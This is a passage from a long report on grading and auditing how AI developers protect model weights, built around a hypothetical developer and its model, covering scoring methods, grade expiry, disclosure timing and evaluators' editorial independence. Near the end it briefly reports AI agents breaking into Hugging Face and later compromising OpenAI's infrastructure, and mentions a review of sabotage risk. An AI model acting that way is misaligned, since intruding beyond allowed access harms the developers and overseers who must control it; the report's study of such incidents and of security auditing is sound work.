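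The reviewers' methods could still help Larkfield's assessor. Suppose Larkfield kept Heron's weights encrypted and released the key only to a machine that could prove, through remote attestation, that it was running approved software. Larkfield itself would then check the proof, and a dishonest administrator would be trying to get around the check. Most of the flaws in WhatsApp's system would matter just as much here. For example, an administrator who could add a program through an unchecked settings file could copy the weights as easily as WhatsApp messages. The assessor could test Larkfield's servers for each of the flaws that WhatsApp repaired.

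Openness would be harder for Larkfield than for WhatsApp. Meta's plan lets outside reviewers see private weights under confidentiality agreements to confirm which model is running. If Larkfield did the same with Heron, every reviewer who took a copy could leak it. Larkfield could publish a fingerprint of the weights without this risk. The fingerprint would show users that the model hadn't changed, but not what it does. Reviewers who needed to know more could test Heron on Larkfield's own machines.

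None of these three reviews is nearly broad enough to cover how a developer protects its weights everywhere. SOC 2 reports cover more of a company than the WhatsApp and Google reviews do, but customers usually have to sign a confidentiality agreement to read one. The auditor also may not have tested any controls on copying weights.

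## Turning findings into a grade with an expiry date

The two reports on WhatsApp together list 49 findings, and few customers have the time or training to read them all. Larkfield's customers and board will want a summary when they decide how far to rely on the company's security. An assessor can summarise the same audit in several forms.

| Form | Example at Larkfield | Who can use it | What it hides |
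|---|---|---|---|
| List of findings | "A contractors' service account can read the checkpoint folder" | Engineers who have to make repairs | How several flaws combine; how Larkfield compares with other companies |
| Pass or fail | "The claim about Heron's weights failed" | A buyer or regulator with a yes-or-no decision to make | How demanding the test was; whether the company failed narrowly or badly |
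| Level reached | "SL2" | A government or large customer that knows which attackers worry it | Progress towards the next level |
| Letter grade | "B" | Journalists and the public | Which parts were weak; what a company has to do for a B |
| Numeric score | "4.2 out of 5" | Insurers comparing thousands of companies; managers tracking change | The margin of error; where the company lost points |

A score with a decimal point is often less precise than it looks. Trail of Bits and NCC often rated the same flaw differently, so a gap of a few tenths between two developers' scores could easily come from the choice of assessor. For model weights, a security level is probably the most useful summary, because it is tied to the kinds of attacker the developer should be able to keep out.

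### Averages and weakest parts

Suppose the assessor scores five parts of Larkfield's infrastructure from 0 to 5. The API gateway, the inference servers and the build system each get 5, and the backups get 4. The research cluster gets 2 because every engineer can read the Heron checkpoint stored there. The average is (5 + 5 + 5 + 4 + 2) / 5 = 4.2. If a B requires an average of at least 3.5 and an A at least 4.5, Larkfield gets a B.

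A thief who wants Heron's weights can ignore the four strong parts and copy the checkpoint. Under a weakest-part rule, the overall score is the lowest of the five, so Larkfield gets 2, which would be a D if that grade starts at 1.5. The rule also changes which repairs improve the grade. Raising the backups from 4 to 5 lifts the average to 4.4, but the weakest-part score stays at 2 because the checkpoint hasn't been fixed.

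The rule is too harsh when the weak part doesn't lead to anything valuable, or when an attacker would still have to get past a stronger defence. It also gives a company that scores 2 on everything the same grade as Larkfield. And it penalises thorough assessors. If each part of a company has a 10 per cent chance of scoring 2 or lower, independently of the others, an assessor who examines five parts has a 41 per cent chance of finding at least one such part (1 − 0.9^5), and an assessor who examines 20 has an 88 per cent chance.

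Scoring the routes to an asset avoids most of these problems. An attacker has to get past every barrier on a route, so a route is roughly as strong as its strongest barrier. But the attacker can choose which route to take, so the asset is only as safe as its weakest route.

| Route to Heron's weights | Barriers | Route's score |
|---|---|---|
| Through the public API | Gateway (5), inference servers (5) | 5 |
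| Through a malicious software update | Build system (5) | 5 |
| Through a stolen backup | Backups (4) | 4 |
| Through the research cluster | Folder permissions (2) | 2 |

Larkfield still scores 2. But if it adds a strict limit on data leaving the cluster, and the limit scores 4, the last route and the overall score both rise to 4. Under the simple weakest-part rule, Larkfield would still get 2 because of the folder permissions. The route method requires the barriers to be independent. If the engineer who can read the folder can also switch off the limit, the two barriers count as one. The method also depends on the assessor finding all the routes, and testers often miss some.

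An assessor who prefers an average can lower it when a company fails one essential requirement. The House Oversight Committee's *OGR Biannual IT Scorecard* (2018) did this for US federal agencies, lowering an agency's overall grade if its chief information officer didn't report to the right person. For an AI developer, the essential requirement could be that no person acting alone can copy the weights.

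### How strong the security is, and how sure the assessor is

Two developers can get the same C for different reasons. At Larkfield, the assessor read the full logs and found a serious weakness in the research cluster, which the company needs to fix. At a rival, the assessor saw only documents, found nothing wrong, and lowered the grade out of caution, so the rival needs to let the assessor see more. A customer who sees only the grades can't tell whether a C reflects a known weakness or limited access.

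The assessor should give one grade for the strength of the security and another for the confidence behind it, which can be an AI Assurance Level (AAL). A result of "2 out of 5, at AAL-2" is a well-supported warning, while "4 out of 5, at AAL-1" is favourable but relies largely on the company's own account.

Missing evidence also needs separate treatment. If a disk failure destroyed the logs for Larkfield's backups, the backups' score could be anything from 0 to 5. The average would then lie between 3.4 and 4.4, and the weakest-part score between 0 and 2. The assessor can publish these ranges. If Larkfield had instead withheld the logs, the assessor could publish only the lower figures.

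### The AI Safety Index

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, probably has the best-known grades for AI developers, but it has no grade for information security. For the July edition, a panel of seven experts reviewed nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain and then averaged the domain grades. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0), followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01.

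The institute relied mainly on public information and a survey that five of the companies answered. It says it can't assess what companies spend on protecting model weights because they rarely disclose this. The nearest indicator, "risk treatment", covers the measures in companies' published safety frameworks. The evidence for Google DeepMind includes a recommendation of SL4 for models that could automate AI research. That recommendation doesn't show that Google has reached SL4, and it refers to RAND's goals and principles rather than the specific controls.

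The index's overall grades can also hide large differences between categories. Anthropic's C+ includes a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for its preparations against existential risk. There are smaller errors in the presentation, such as OpenAI's score of 2.28 being a C in the results table and a C+ in the text. The C is probably right, because the table seems to round down. It gives xAI an F for 0.65, and a D− starts at 0.7. The Future of Life Institute's web page also describes a different scale, without pluses or minuses.

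### Ratings from outside scans

Companies such as Bitsight and SecurityScorecard rate other companies' security without their cooperation. SecurityScorecard's *The Evolution of CyberSecurity Risk Ratings* (2020) describes three steps: find machines on the internet, work out which company each one belongs to, and measure how well the company runs them. An academic model of hacking risk, *STRisk* (2024), uses similar evidence, including open network ports, web certificates and blacklists of addresses linked to attacks or spam.

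SecurityScorecard (2024) computes a weighted average of more than 200 types of measurement for over 12 million organisations. Bitsight's scores run from 250 to 900 and change daily, according to IHS Markit's *Expanding our cybersecurity factors to global markets*. Rating companies keep their exact formulas secret (*Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings*, 2026), so a company with a poor score may struggle to find out why.

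A scan of Larkfield could detect an expired certificate on the API gateway, but not that every engineer can read the checkpoint, because the research cluster isn't visible from the internet. A rating company can also assign a machine to the wrong owner, or miss one that a supplier runs for Larkfield.

Several studies have tested whether these ratings predict breaches:

- Bitsight's *From the Server Room to the Board Room* compared the ratings of 27,458 companies with a database of 2,671 breaches. Companies rated 400 or below were more than five times as likely to have had a publicly disclosed breach as those rated 700 or above.
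- SecurityScorecard used 2,228 breaches among 99,076 organisations from 2017 to 2019 to set the weights in its formula. HIPAA Journal reports that companies with a B are 2.9 times as likely to suffer a breach as those with a strong A.
- The insurance group Marsh McLennan found that 14 Bitsight measures, including the overall rating, correlated with security incidents. It chose the method itself, according to Intelligent Insurer's *New Marsh study finds link between cybersecurity incidents and ratings* (2022), though Bitsight released the results.
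- University researchers found that hospitals with low Bitsight ratings had a significant risk of a breach. Bitsight's summary, Burton's *Independent Study Finds Hospitals With Low Bitsight Ratings Have Greater Breach Risk*, puts that risk at 38.3 to 49.4 per cent a year, but the study's abstract gives 14 to 33 per cent.

A fifth study is weaker evidence than Bitsight's publicity suggests. *Risky Business* (Edwards, Jacobs and Forrest, 2019) analysed 3.2 billion of Bitsight's measurements of nearly 37,000 organisations and found that some visible faults, such as badly configured encryption, were associated with more infections by botnets (networks of hijacked computers). Campanelli's *Research Paper Validates Security Ratings' Correlation to Likelihood of Breach*, on Bitsight's website, presents this as support for predicting breaches, but an infected office computer is not necessarily a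 breach. One of the three researchers had worked for Bitsight.

The ratings probably contain some information about breaches, since Marsh McLennan and the hospital researchers found a link, as did the companies that sell the ratings. It is less clear how much, because large companies have both more machines for a scanner to find fault with and more data to steal, so size could explain part of the link in a simple comparison like Bitsight's. *Supply Chain Characteristics as Predictors of Cyber Risk* (2022) also warns that companies report breaches inconsistently and that outside ratings miss much of a company's internal security.

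Even a real difference in risk may do little to help a customer choose between Larkfield and one rival. SecurityScorecard's data contain about 2.2 breaches per 100 organisations over three years. If an A-rated company had a 1 per cent chance of a breach and a B-rated one 2.9 per cent, about 97 of every 100 B-rated companies would still have no breach. That difference is much more useful to an insurer with 10,000 clients. These studies also do not test whether the ratings predict theft of model weights, which is too rare, and perhaps too seldom disclosed, for this kind of analysis.

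### The STAR registry

The Cloud Security Alliance runs a public registry called STAR, in which companies list security assessments of their cloud services. A higher level in STAR means that more checking was done, which gives more confidence in the assessment but doesn't necessarily mean the service is more secure. For Level 1, a company answers a questionnaire about its own controls. Level 2 requires an outside audit or certification. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* applies the same system to AI services.

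A company can add a badge to its Level 1 entry by having an AI program score its answers. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the program assesses how complete and clear the answers are and the maturity of the governance they describe. The scoring doesn't include an outside audit of the company's systems. The fee is $595 for up to ten attempts in a year.

"Level 2" can also mean different things. Anthropic's entry, which dates from October 2025, showed Level 2 in March 2026 based on a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI responsibly, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025). In November 2025, the alliance launched a separate Level 2 for AI, which required that certificate, a completed AI security questionnaire and an automated score, according to its *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*. Microsoft and Zendesk had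 met the full requirements by May 2026, according to Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don't Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026). None of these entries shows how hard it would be to steal a model's weights.

### Congress's scorecards

A congressional subcommittee has given federal agencies letter grades from A to F for how they manage information technology since November 2015, according to the GAO, Congress's audit office. Agencies got a separate grade for cybersecurity, which for some years combined inspectors general's assessments with performance against ten government-wide targets. Only the Nuclear Regulatory Commission got an A for cybersecurity in the tenth scorecard. MeriTalk attributes that grade to the inspector general's assessment of the agency and to the agency meeting all ten targets.

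In July 2022, data on the targets were no longer available, so the committee graded cybersecurity on the inspectors' reports alone. GovCIO Media's *Cyber Data Gaps Lower FITARA Scores* reports that ten agencies got Fs and nine got Ds. Seven months earlier, six had got Ds and none had got Fs. Nextgov's *Lawmakers Float FITARA Changes as Scores Get Dragged Down by Missing Data* (2022) reports that witnesses told lawmakers the missing data made the new scores unreliable. Someone who saw only the letters might have thought the agencies' security had collapsed. A separate mark for confidence would have shown that the grades were based on incomplete data.

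The committee added a new cybersecurity category to the next edition, in December 2022. The General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, was the only agency to reach 90 per cent, and the Interior Department came last with 68, according to ExecutiveGov's *15th FITARA Scorecard Launches With New Category for Federal Cybersecurity Progress*. These grades aren't current, as lawmakers have published further scorecards since.

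Old grades can also be a poor guide to the present. The Small Business Administration was one of two agencies with an A for cybersecurity in July 2021, according to Bloomberg Law's *This Is IT* (2021). Its inspector general's *Fiscal Year 2025 Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA)* found that the agency applied its security policies inconsistently, and rated its security programme below "effective". The two assessments used different methods, so the agency's security may not have got worse, but a customer relying on the A in 2025 would have been misled.

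### When a grade should lapse

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to lapse automatically when an important condition fails. A grade could lapse at the end of a fixed term, or after a major change, a serious incident, or a failure of monitoring.

A fixed term is the simplest kind of expiry to enforce. The Cloud Security Alliance treats a Level 1 self-assessment as valid for one year. A Level 2 certificate lasts three years, according to Copla's *CSA STAR*. Three years seems far too long for a developer that may replace its models and much of its hardware in that time. OpenAI renewed its self-assessment for the API and several versions of ChatGPT on June 24, 2025. By late August 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for OpenAI API, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Teams, ChatGPT Edu* (2024) showed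 it as "Deprecated", a label that the alliance says doesn't necessarily mean the company has broken any rule. Leaving old entries up with a clear label is good practice, because customers can see that an assessment existed and that nobody has renewed it.

A grade's term should start when the evidence ends, because reports often take months to appear. In August 2026 the Treasury Department's inspector general published an outside firm's evaluation of a small federal council (Treasury OIG, 2026). The firm rated the council's security "effective" for the year that ended on March 31. A one-year grade starting on the publication date would expire about 17 months after the evidence ended.

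A major change should end the grade before its expiry date, but the assessor has to define "major" beforehand. Larkfield makes about 12,000 software changes in six months, so a grade would end almost immediately if every change counted. Major changes should include a move to a new cloud host, new approval software, and a supplier's new access to the weights. Usually only part of the grade needs to lapse. If Larkfield replaces its backup system, the assessor can withdraw the backup score and keep the gateway score.

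After a serious incident, the assessor should suspend the grade until they know how the intruder got in. The intrusion doesn't prove that the grade was wrong. Larkfield's assessor considered a thief with one login, so a break-in by a state using an unknown software flaw wouldn't contradict the result, although customers would still want to know about it. An assessor who finds something dangerous halfway through an audit should report it without waiting for the final report. The inspector general of the US National Archives issued a separate alert, *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Identified During the Fiscal Year (FY) 2026 FISMA Audit*, about weaknesses that penetration testing found during a yearly audit.

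Monitoring can fail without anyone noticing. If the program that scans for unapproved copies of Heron stops working, Larkfield gets no alarms, which is also what happens when there are no unapproved copies. The program should therefore send a signed message after each completed scan, and the grade should lapse if several messages in a row don't arrive.

### Annual certificates and continuous monitoring

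| | Annual certificate | Continuous monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before a new fault comes to light | Up to a year | Minutes or days, if a program checks for that fault |
| Best suited to | Staff vetting, management, code, attempts to break in | Permissions, server settings, software versions, data leaving the network |
| Main blind spot | Changes after the assessor leaves | Bribery, and any fault that nobody wrote a check for |
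| Who controls the evidence | Mostly the assessor, if access is good | Often the developer, unless the assessor receives the results directly |

If a fault is equally likely to appear on any day of the year and the next annual audit always finds it, the fault will go undetected for six months on average. A daily scan would find the same fault within a day. But a scan wouldn't reveal that engineers approve each other's requests without reading them.

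A "continuous" assessment can also be one that no outsider checks. Hyperproof's *CSA STAR* describes one such option in the registry, for which companies update their own self-assessment every 30 days, which keeps the answers recent.

Larkfield would do best to combine the two approaches. Brundage and colleagues recommend periodic deep assessments for things that change slowly, such as governance, extra reviews after new releases or serious incidents, and automated monitoring for settings that change quickly. The industry certification scheme that Mitch and colleagues sketch also continues monitoring after a company joins the public register. Larkfield's published grade could read:

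> The assessor grades the protection of Heron's weights against a thief with one valid login at 2 out of 5, with AAL-2 confidence. The least protected route is through the research cluster. The assessor did not examine the cloud host's staff or buildings. The evidence covers 1 January to 30 June 2027, and the grade expires on 30 June 2028. It lapses earlier if Larkfield changes its cloud host or approval software, if anyone copies the weights without a second person's approval, or if the daily scan for copies fails three days in a row.

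If Larkfield repairs the cluster in September 2027, the assessor can raise the score after a fix review. The expiry date should stay the same, because the evidence about the rest of the infrastructure would be no newer.

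## Deciding what to publish, and whether it helps attackers

Larkfield's sample grade lists the research cluster as the least protected route to Heron's weights. Customers could use that information to ask when Larkfield will repair the cluster, but it could also help a thief decide where to start. Larkfield and its assessor therefore have to work out which facts help customers more than thieves, and the answer changes as the repairs progress.

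### How publication could help or harm

Customers can't see how well a developer protects its servers, so a developer that spends heavily on security looks much like one that only claims to. Published grades let customers choose better-protected services, insurers charge the developers of those services less, and regulators inspect the other developers first. A developer embarrassed by a bad grade may also fix its security problems to avoid another.

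A thief with time to attack only one developer can use published grades to pick the weakest, and a published description of a flaw saves the thief the work of finding it. The prospect of publication may also weaken the audit, because a developer that expects a public result has a reason to ask for a narrow scope, hire a lenient assessor and tell its staff to say little.

Some invented numbers show how the first two effects trade off. Suppose a thief will attack one of five developers at some point in the year. An attack on the weakest would succeed 60 per cent of the time, and an attack on any of the others 10 per cent. If the thief can't tell them apart, the average chance of success is (60 + 4 × 10) / 5 = 20 per cent. A published grade sends the thief to the weakest developer, where the chance is 60 per cent. Once that developer catches up with the rest, it falls to 10 per cent. If the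 repair takes a fraction *f* of the year, publication breaks even when

60*f* + 10(1 − *f*) = 20

which gives *f* = 0.2, or 73 days. A faster repair means that publication made theft less likely over the year, and a slower one means that it made theft more likely.

The calculation assumes that a thief learns nothing without the published grade and that the developer would never fix the problem without it. Both assumptions are doubtful. A patient state could find the weakest developer through its own reconnaissance, and would then learn little from the grade. A developer told of a bad result privately might fix the problem before any thief learns of it. One experiment, on spam rather than model weights, tested whether a private warning is enough.

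### Shaming the senders of spam

Hijacked computers send most spam, so an organisation that sends a lot of it probably has other security problems. Outsiders can also count the messages without the organisation's help. For *Improving Internet Security Through Information Disclosure* (2013), Tang, Linden and colleagues used such counts to publish monthly lists of the ten networks that sent the most spam in the United States, Canada, Belgium and Turkey. They collected the same data in Indonesia, Malaysia, the Netherlands and Iran but did not publish it.

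Researchers followed 1,718 networks between May 2011 and January 2012 and found that public listing reduced outgoing spam by about 16 per cent. The security chief of a medical centre that came top of the list told them he had then traced thousands of messages to one user and stopped them by asking her to change her password. However, the researchers picked four countries where they could promote their website instead of choosing at random, so anything else that reduced spam in those countries that year could have inflated the result.

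They also found that the more spam the worst network sent, the less likely other organisations were to reduce their own. Public grades for AI developers could have the same side effect, since companies with a C may feel comfortable if another gets an F.

In a stronger test, described in *Cybersecurity Policies Design and Evaluation*, He, Lee and colleagues (2015) randomly divided 7,919 American organisations into three equal groups. The first group received no emails. Each organisation in the second got two, in January and March 2014, with its spam counts, the addresses of its infected machines and its rank within its industry. The third group got the same emails with a note that anyone could look up the results on a public website.

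Across all the organisations, neither treatment had a statistically significant effect over the following six months. Public listing did have one among the heaviest quarter of spammers, those that had been sending at least 48 messages a month. Their spam fell by roughly 25 to 30 per cent compared with similar organisations that heard nothing. (He and colleagues write that these organisations sent "only about 30%" of the spam, but the estimates in their own table don't support such a large fall.)

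The private emails seem to have had a weaker effect that faded. In the months just after each email, heavy spammers who got only these emails sent about 15 per cent less spam. Over the full six months the reduction was about 7 per cent, which could easily have been due to chance. Larkfield's board might react similarly to a confidential audit report, making a few urgent repairs and then moving on to other priorities.

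The finding about public listing rests on one of four subgroups, so it would be less convincing on its own. But *Information Disclosure and Security Vulnerability Awareness*, a randomised trial by Zhuang, Choi and colleagues on 1,262 firms in six Asian countries and regions, also found less spam after emails combined with a public website. The effect on the hosting of phishing sites, which imitate real websites to steal passwords, was marginal. Andrew Whinston of the University of Texas worked on all three studies, so confirmation from a separate group would be useful. He would like the US government to fund a body that monitors companies' security and names the worst offenders, according to the McCombs School of Business' *Spam Shaming to Improve Cybersecurity*.

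A public grade for AI developers would, like these rankings, compare companies with their rivals, but the differences matter more. An organisation shamed for sending spam could respond in an afternoon by changing a password, which is far easier than rebuilding the way a company stores its model weights. The researchers also measured spam rather than break-ins, and they did so from outside, so the organisations had no way to ask for a gentler measurement. The trials therefore support the claim that shame prompts repairs, but they can't show whether publication attracts thieves or weakens audits.

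### Breach notices and restaurant grades

American states began requiring companies to tell people when their personal data had been stolen in 2003, and 46 states had such laws by August 2012. In 2011, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti used the laws' different starting dates to estimate their effect. They compared identity theft reports across states from 2002 to 2009 and found that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by an average of 6.1 per cent.

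That effect is modest but worthwhile, and it came from mandatory disclosure. The cause is less clear. Companies may have improved their security to avoid sending embarrassing letters, or the people who got the letters may have protected themselves by closing accounts and watching their bank statements. Only the first explanation would carry over to model weights, because a customer who learns that someone has copied Heron can't make the copy less dangerous.

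Breach notices also come after the harm that a grade is meant to prevent. Investors' reactions to breaches give little reason to think a poor grade would be expensive. Tang and colleagues cite one study in which share prices fell significantly only when a breach exposed confidential data, and another that found no significant long-run effect.

The letter grade in a restaurant's window is a closer match. In 2003 Jin and Leslie reported that hygiene grades in Los Angeles raised inspection scores and reduced food poisoning. The fall in illness mattered more, because scores could also rise if inspectors became more lenient. But in 2019 Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader reanalysed the evidence and attributed the apparent fall largely to an unrelated salmonella outbreak. It is therefore uncertain, even for restaurants, whether public grades reduced food poisoning.

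### What happens when someone publishes a flaw

Publishing the details of a flaw is riskier than publishing a grade, and researchers have studied it for longer. In 2010 Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang examined how quickly software companies released patches to repair flaws. Once a flaw was public, a company that hadn't yet patched it became almost two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment.

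According to Tang and colleagues, early work by Arora and colleagues found that disclosure increased the number of attacks. In 2006, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang studied attacks recorded by decoy computers and found that patches for flaws that were already public reduced attacks, but patches for flaws that nobody had yet published caused a spike. The spike probably occurs because attackers can compare the old software with the new to see what changed, while many users take weeks to install the update.

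Most of Larkfield's flaws differ from these because Larkfield runs its own servers, so once it repairs a flaw, no customer is left with the old version. For example, the service account that could read the checkpoint folder is a danger only until Larkfield changes its permissions. This is a good reason to publish details only after a repair.

One exception is a flaw in a supplier's product, because other companies may still be using that product after Larkfield has finished its repair. The assessor should tell the supplier first and withhold that part of the report until the other users have had time to update. A partial repair can also leave another way to use the same flaw, as happened when Larkfield fixed the service account but overlooked the backup program. The assessor should therefore release details only after the fix review.

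A grade reveals much less than a list of flaws, so it is probably less dangerous than these studies suggest. But the main risk from a grade is that it helps attackers choose among companies, which the studies don't examine. American electricity regulators had to judge that risk with little evidence.

### Why electricity regulators kept the names secret

Companies that run the North American power grid must follow security rules written and enforced by NERC. When a company broke them, NERC used to publish a notice of the penalty without naming the company. Journalists and campaigners often wanted to know more. In early 2019 NERC announced a $10 million penalty for 127 violations by an unnamed company, and reporters soon identified it as Duke Energy.

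In August 2019, after a surge of freedom of information requests for the names of companies, the staffs of NERC and its federal overseer, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, proposed a compromise. Each notice would have a public cover letter with the company's name, the standards it had violated and the size of the penalty. The description of the violation and the repair would stay secret. Supporters argued that the public had a right to know which companies were breaking the rules and that publicity would encourage them to comply.

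In September 2020 the two staffs withdrew the proposal and decided to treat the entire filing as confidential. NERC stopped publishing even the notices that left out companies' names. The staffs had concluded that the proposal wouldn't protect the grid well enough, because an attacker could combine a company's name and the standard it had violated with other public information to choose a target. Utilities had also warned that naming companies would make them less willing to report their own violations, and the regulators rely heavily on those reports.

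This case suggests that even a grade might not be harmless, because the compromise revealed little more than a grade would. But the regulators relied on judgement and the comments they received, not on a measured rise in attacks. Publication was also less useful in their industry than it would be in AI. Most households can't switch to another power grid, so customers couldn't reward a well-protected one, and the regulators already knew who had broken the rules and could fine them. AI developers' customers can switch more easily, and in most places no regulator would step in if a developer ignored a bad audit.

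The warning about self-reporting deserves more weight. For a 2023 study of how companies investigate breaches, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods conducted more than 60 interviews with lawyers, insurers, investigators and others. They found that lawyers who feared a report might come out in court often told investigators to leave out recommendations or not to write a report at all. The companies still wanted to know how the intruder got in, but they gave up a written record that could have helped them prevent the next breach. A developer that expected its assessor's full findings to become public might well limit what the assessor wrote down.

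The Bank of England avoids most of this problem in its CBEST scheme. Each year it publishes the weaknesses that testers found across all the financial firms they attacked, but doesn't name the firms or publish their individual results. Other firms can check themselves for the same faults, and the tested firms have less reason to hide anything. Customers can't find out which bank did badly, but the public can tolerate this because regulators see each firm's results and track its repairs.

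A themes-only policy would work less well for frontier AI. The Bank had 13 tests to summarise in 2025, drawn from a large industry. If an assessor published themes from four AI developers and mentioned that one trained its models on a particular supplier's chips, many readers could guess which one. To prevent this, the assessor would have to write vaguely or combine several years of tests. More importantly, nobody would be privately pressing the developers to fix the problems found. Themes could usefully accompany a public grade for each developer, but would be a poor replacement for it until a regulator can order repairs.

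### Who should get what, and when

The evidence favours publishing the grade after a delay and keeping unfixed flaws secret. The case is not strong, since nobody has tested this approach on AI developers. Larkfield could follow a timetable like this one.

| When | Who | What they get | What stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| As soon as the assessor finds a serious flaw | The staff who will repair it; any supplier whose product is at fault | The flaw and how to reproduce it | Findings unrelated to their work |
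| End of the audit | The board, and a regulator if one has the power to act | The full report | Names of employees who spoke in confidence |
| 30 days later | Large customers and insurers, under a confidentiality agreement | The claim, result, exclusions and repair dates | How to use any open flaw |
| 90 days after the full report, or sooner if the repairs are finished | Everyone | The grade, its confidence level, the scope and the number of serious flaws still open | Where the open flaws are |
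| After each fix review | Everyone | How the repaired flaw worked | Anything that endangers other companies with the same flaw |

Software security researchers often give a company ninety days to repair a flaw before they publish it. Without a deadline, the company could delay publication indefinitely by not making the repair. If Larkfield hasn't finished by then, the assessor publishes the grade anyway but keeps the flaw's location secret. This carries some risk, but the deadline gives Larkfield a reason to hurry that a private report alone would not.

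Larkfield should commit to a publication timetable before the audit. If it waits for the result, it will be tempted to publish a grade of 4 but withhold a 2. Customers and thieves would soon learn to treat silence as a bad grade, so withholding the result would no longer hide it, and Larkfield still wouldn't have given an honest account of its problems.

Developers covered by the Illinois law will have only the 30 days it allows, though they can redact flaws they haven't fixed. They could start repairs sooner if the assessor warned them about flaws during the audit.

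Suppose Larkfield's board gets the full report on 31 July 2027. Ninety days later the company has closed one route to the weights but not another. Its public summary could read:

> **Public summary, 29 October 2027.** An outside assessor tested whether a thief with one valid login could copy the weights of Larkfield's Heron model without a second person's approval. The assessor found two ways to do so and grades this protection at 2 out of 5, with AAL-2 confidence. The first route was a service account, used by contractors for night repairs, that could read a folder containing a full copy of the weights. Larkfield removed this permission in September, and the assessor confirmed that the route is closed. The second route is still open. *The system and account on the second route are withheld until repair because a thief could use them.* Contractors used the first account 40 times in the period.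 Repair records explain 31 of these sessions, and Larkfield is investigating the other nine. The assessor found no record of a copy leaving the company. *How long Larkfield keeps its logs and which events they miss are withheld permanently because an intruder could use this information to avoid detection.* *The name of the contractors' employer, which a contract protects, is withheld at Larkfield's request. The assessor does not think readers need it to judge the result.* The assessor did not examine customer data, safety filters, availability, or the cloud host's staff and buildings. Larkfield removed nothing else that affects these conclusions. The grade expires on 30 June 2028.

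A customer would want to know that nine sessions were unexplained, and no thief could use that number, though Larkfield's managers would probably like to cut it because it looks bad. The assessor can test any proposed cut by asking what the information would let an attacker do that they couldn't do otherwise.

Each note about withheld material gives the kind of material and the reason for leaving it out, so readers can judge how much they are missing. Evaluators of AI models already do something similar. After METR published its evaluation of GPT-5, Sato, a METR staff member, listed what it had redacted, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning and further details of a checklist about the evaluation, and said that none of it had affected the conclusions. A second reader can also check what was withheld. METR (2025) reviewed the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk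 that its models might sabotage its work, so at least one outsider could judge whether the cuts were reasonable.

### Who controls the report

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But on October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters for an investigation carried by The Indian Express.

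The companies' main concern was trade secrets. Evaluators who work inside a developer could take what they learn to a rival, and a published finding could reveal how the developer builds its models. The negotiators discussed having the developer's employees watch the evaluators work, which would make leaks less likely but also make it hard for an engineer to speak freely. Another person told Reuters that the information a company most wants to protect can be the same information readers need to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments over redactions.

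Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports, and that it normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. Neither answer quite rules out the control that Reuters described, since a contract can give a company power over a report without letting it approve the whole text. Reuters saw one contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

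Anthropic's position appears to have softened within days. By October 8 its talks with some evaluators had progressed, and a week later it announced its terms. Evaluators in the lowest of its three access tiers need approval to publish. Those in the upper two can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions. METR, which is in the top tier, can publicly object to a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed, according to NDTV. That right is valuable because a company would have to weigh the embarrassment of a public objection against the benefit of each redaction.

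The report on the Hugging Face break-in shows how a developer can control what investigators publish. OpenAI agreed at the start that METR and Redwood Research could describe the broad scope and terms of their work, but it could redact anything else that wasn't already public, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The private version contained more than 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 on intellectual property grounds, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some figures and part of one agent's name.

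METR and Redwood marked the places where they had paraphrased and said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. This gives readers some assurance, because METR and Redwood had seen the full material. But they also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. Those edits may well have improved the report, but they are harder for readers to assess than redactions, because an assessor can't mark a paragraph that has been made less alarming as easily as a missing number.

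The public may have missed more because of the investigation's limited scope than because of the redactions. The investigation did not cover the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure or the company's planned repairs. OpenAI had described the compromise in a conference talk, but verifying that account was not part of METR and Redwood's job. Even without redactions, the report would have contained little outside assessment of OpenAI's infrastructure security.

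METR has been open about similar compromises elsewhere. It acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that some interesting supporting details were left out without a note in the text. It also set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, withheld some unflattering claims, and let companies leave the project without an announcement. Anthropic could review and edit the summary of Claude Opus 5.5, though METR approved the final version, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. These arrangements still improve on METR's earliest work with GPT-4 and Claude, all done under confidentiality agreements, as METR explains in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*.

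An infrastructure assessor should have fewer arguments about trade secrets than someone who studies models, because the assessor can disclose that one login gave access to the weight storage without revealing anything about Heron's design. Arguments about security will be more common, and harder for outsiders to judge, because almost any embarrassing finding about a server could in theory help an attacker.

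Larkfield's contract can settle most of this in advance. The assessor should decide the grade, the conclusions and the wording. Larkfield should get two weeks to correct errors and propose cuts. The cuts should be limited to unfixed flaws, defensive details an intruder could use, personal data and a short list of trade secrets. If the two sides disagree, a security expert they both chose before the audit should see the passage and decide within a week. The assessor should publish on the agreed date even if Larkfield hasn't replied, leaving out only the passages still in dispute and marking where they were.

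## Preventing developers from preparing only for the test

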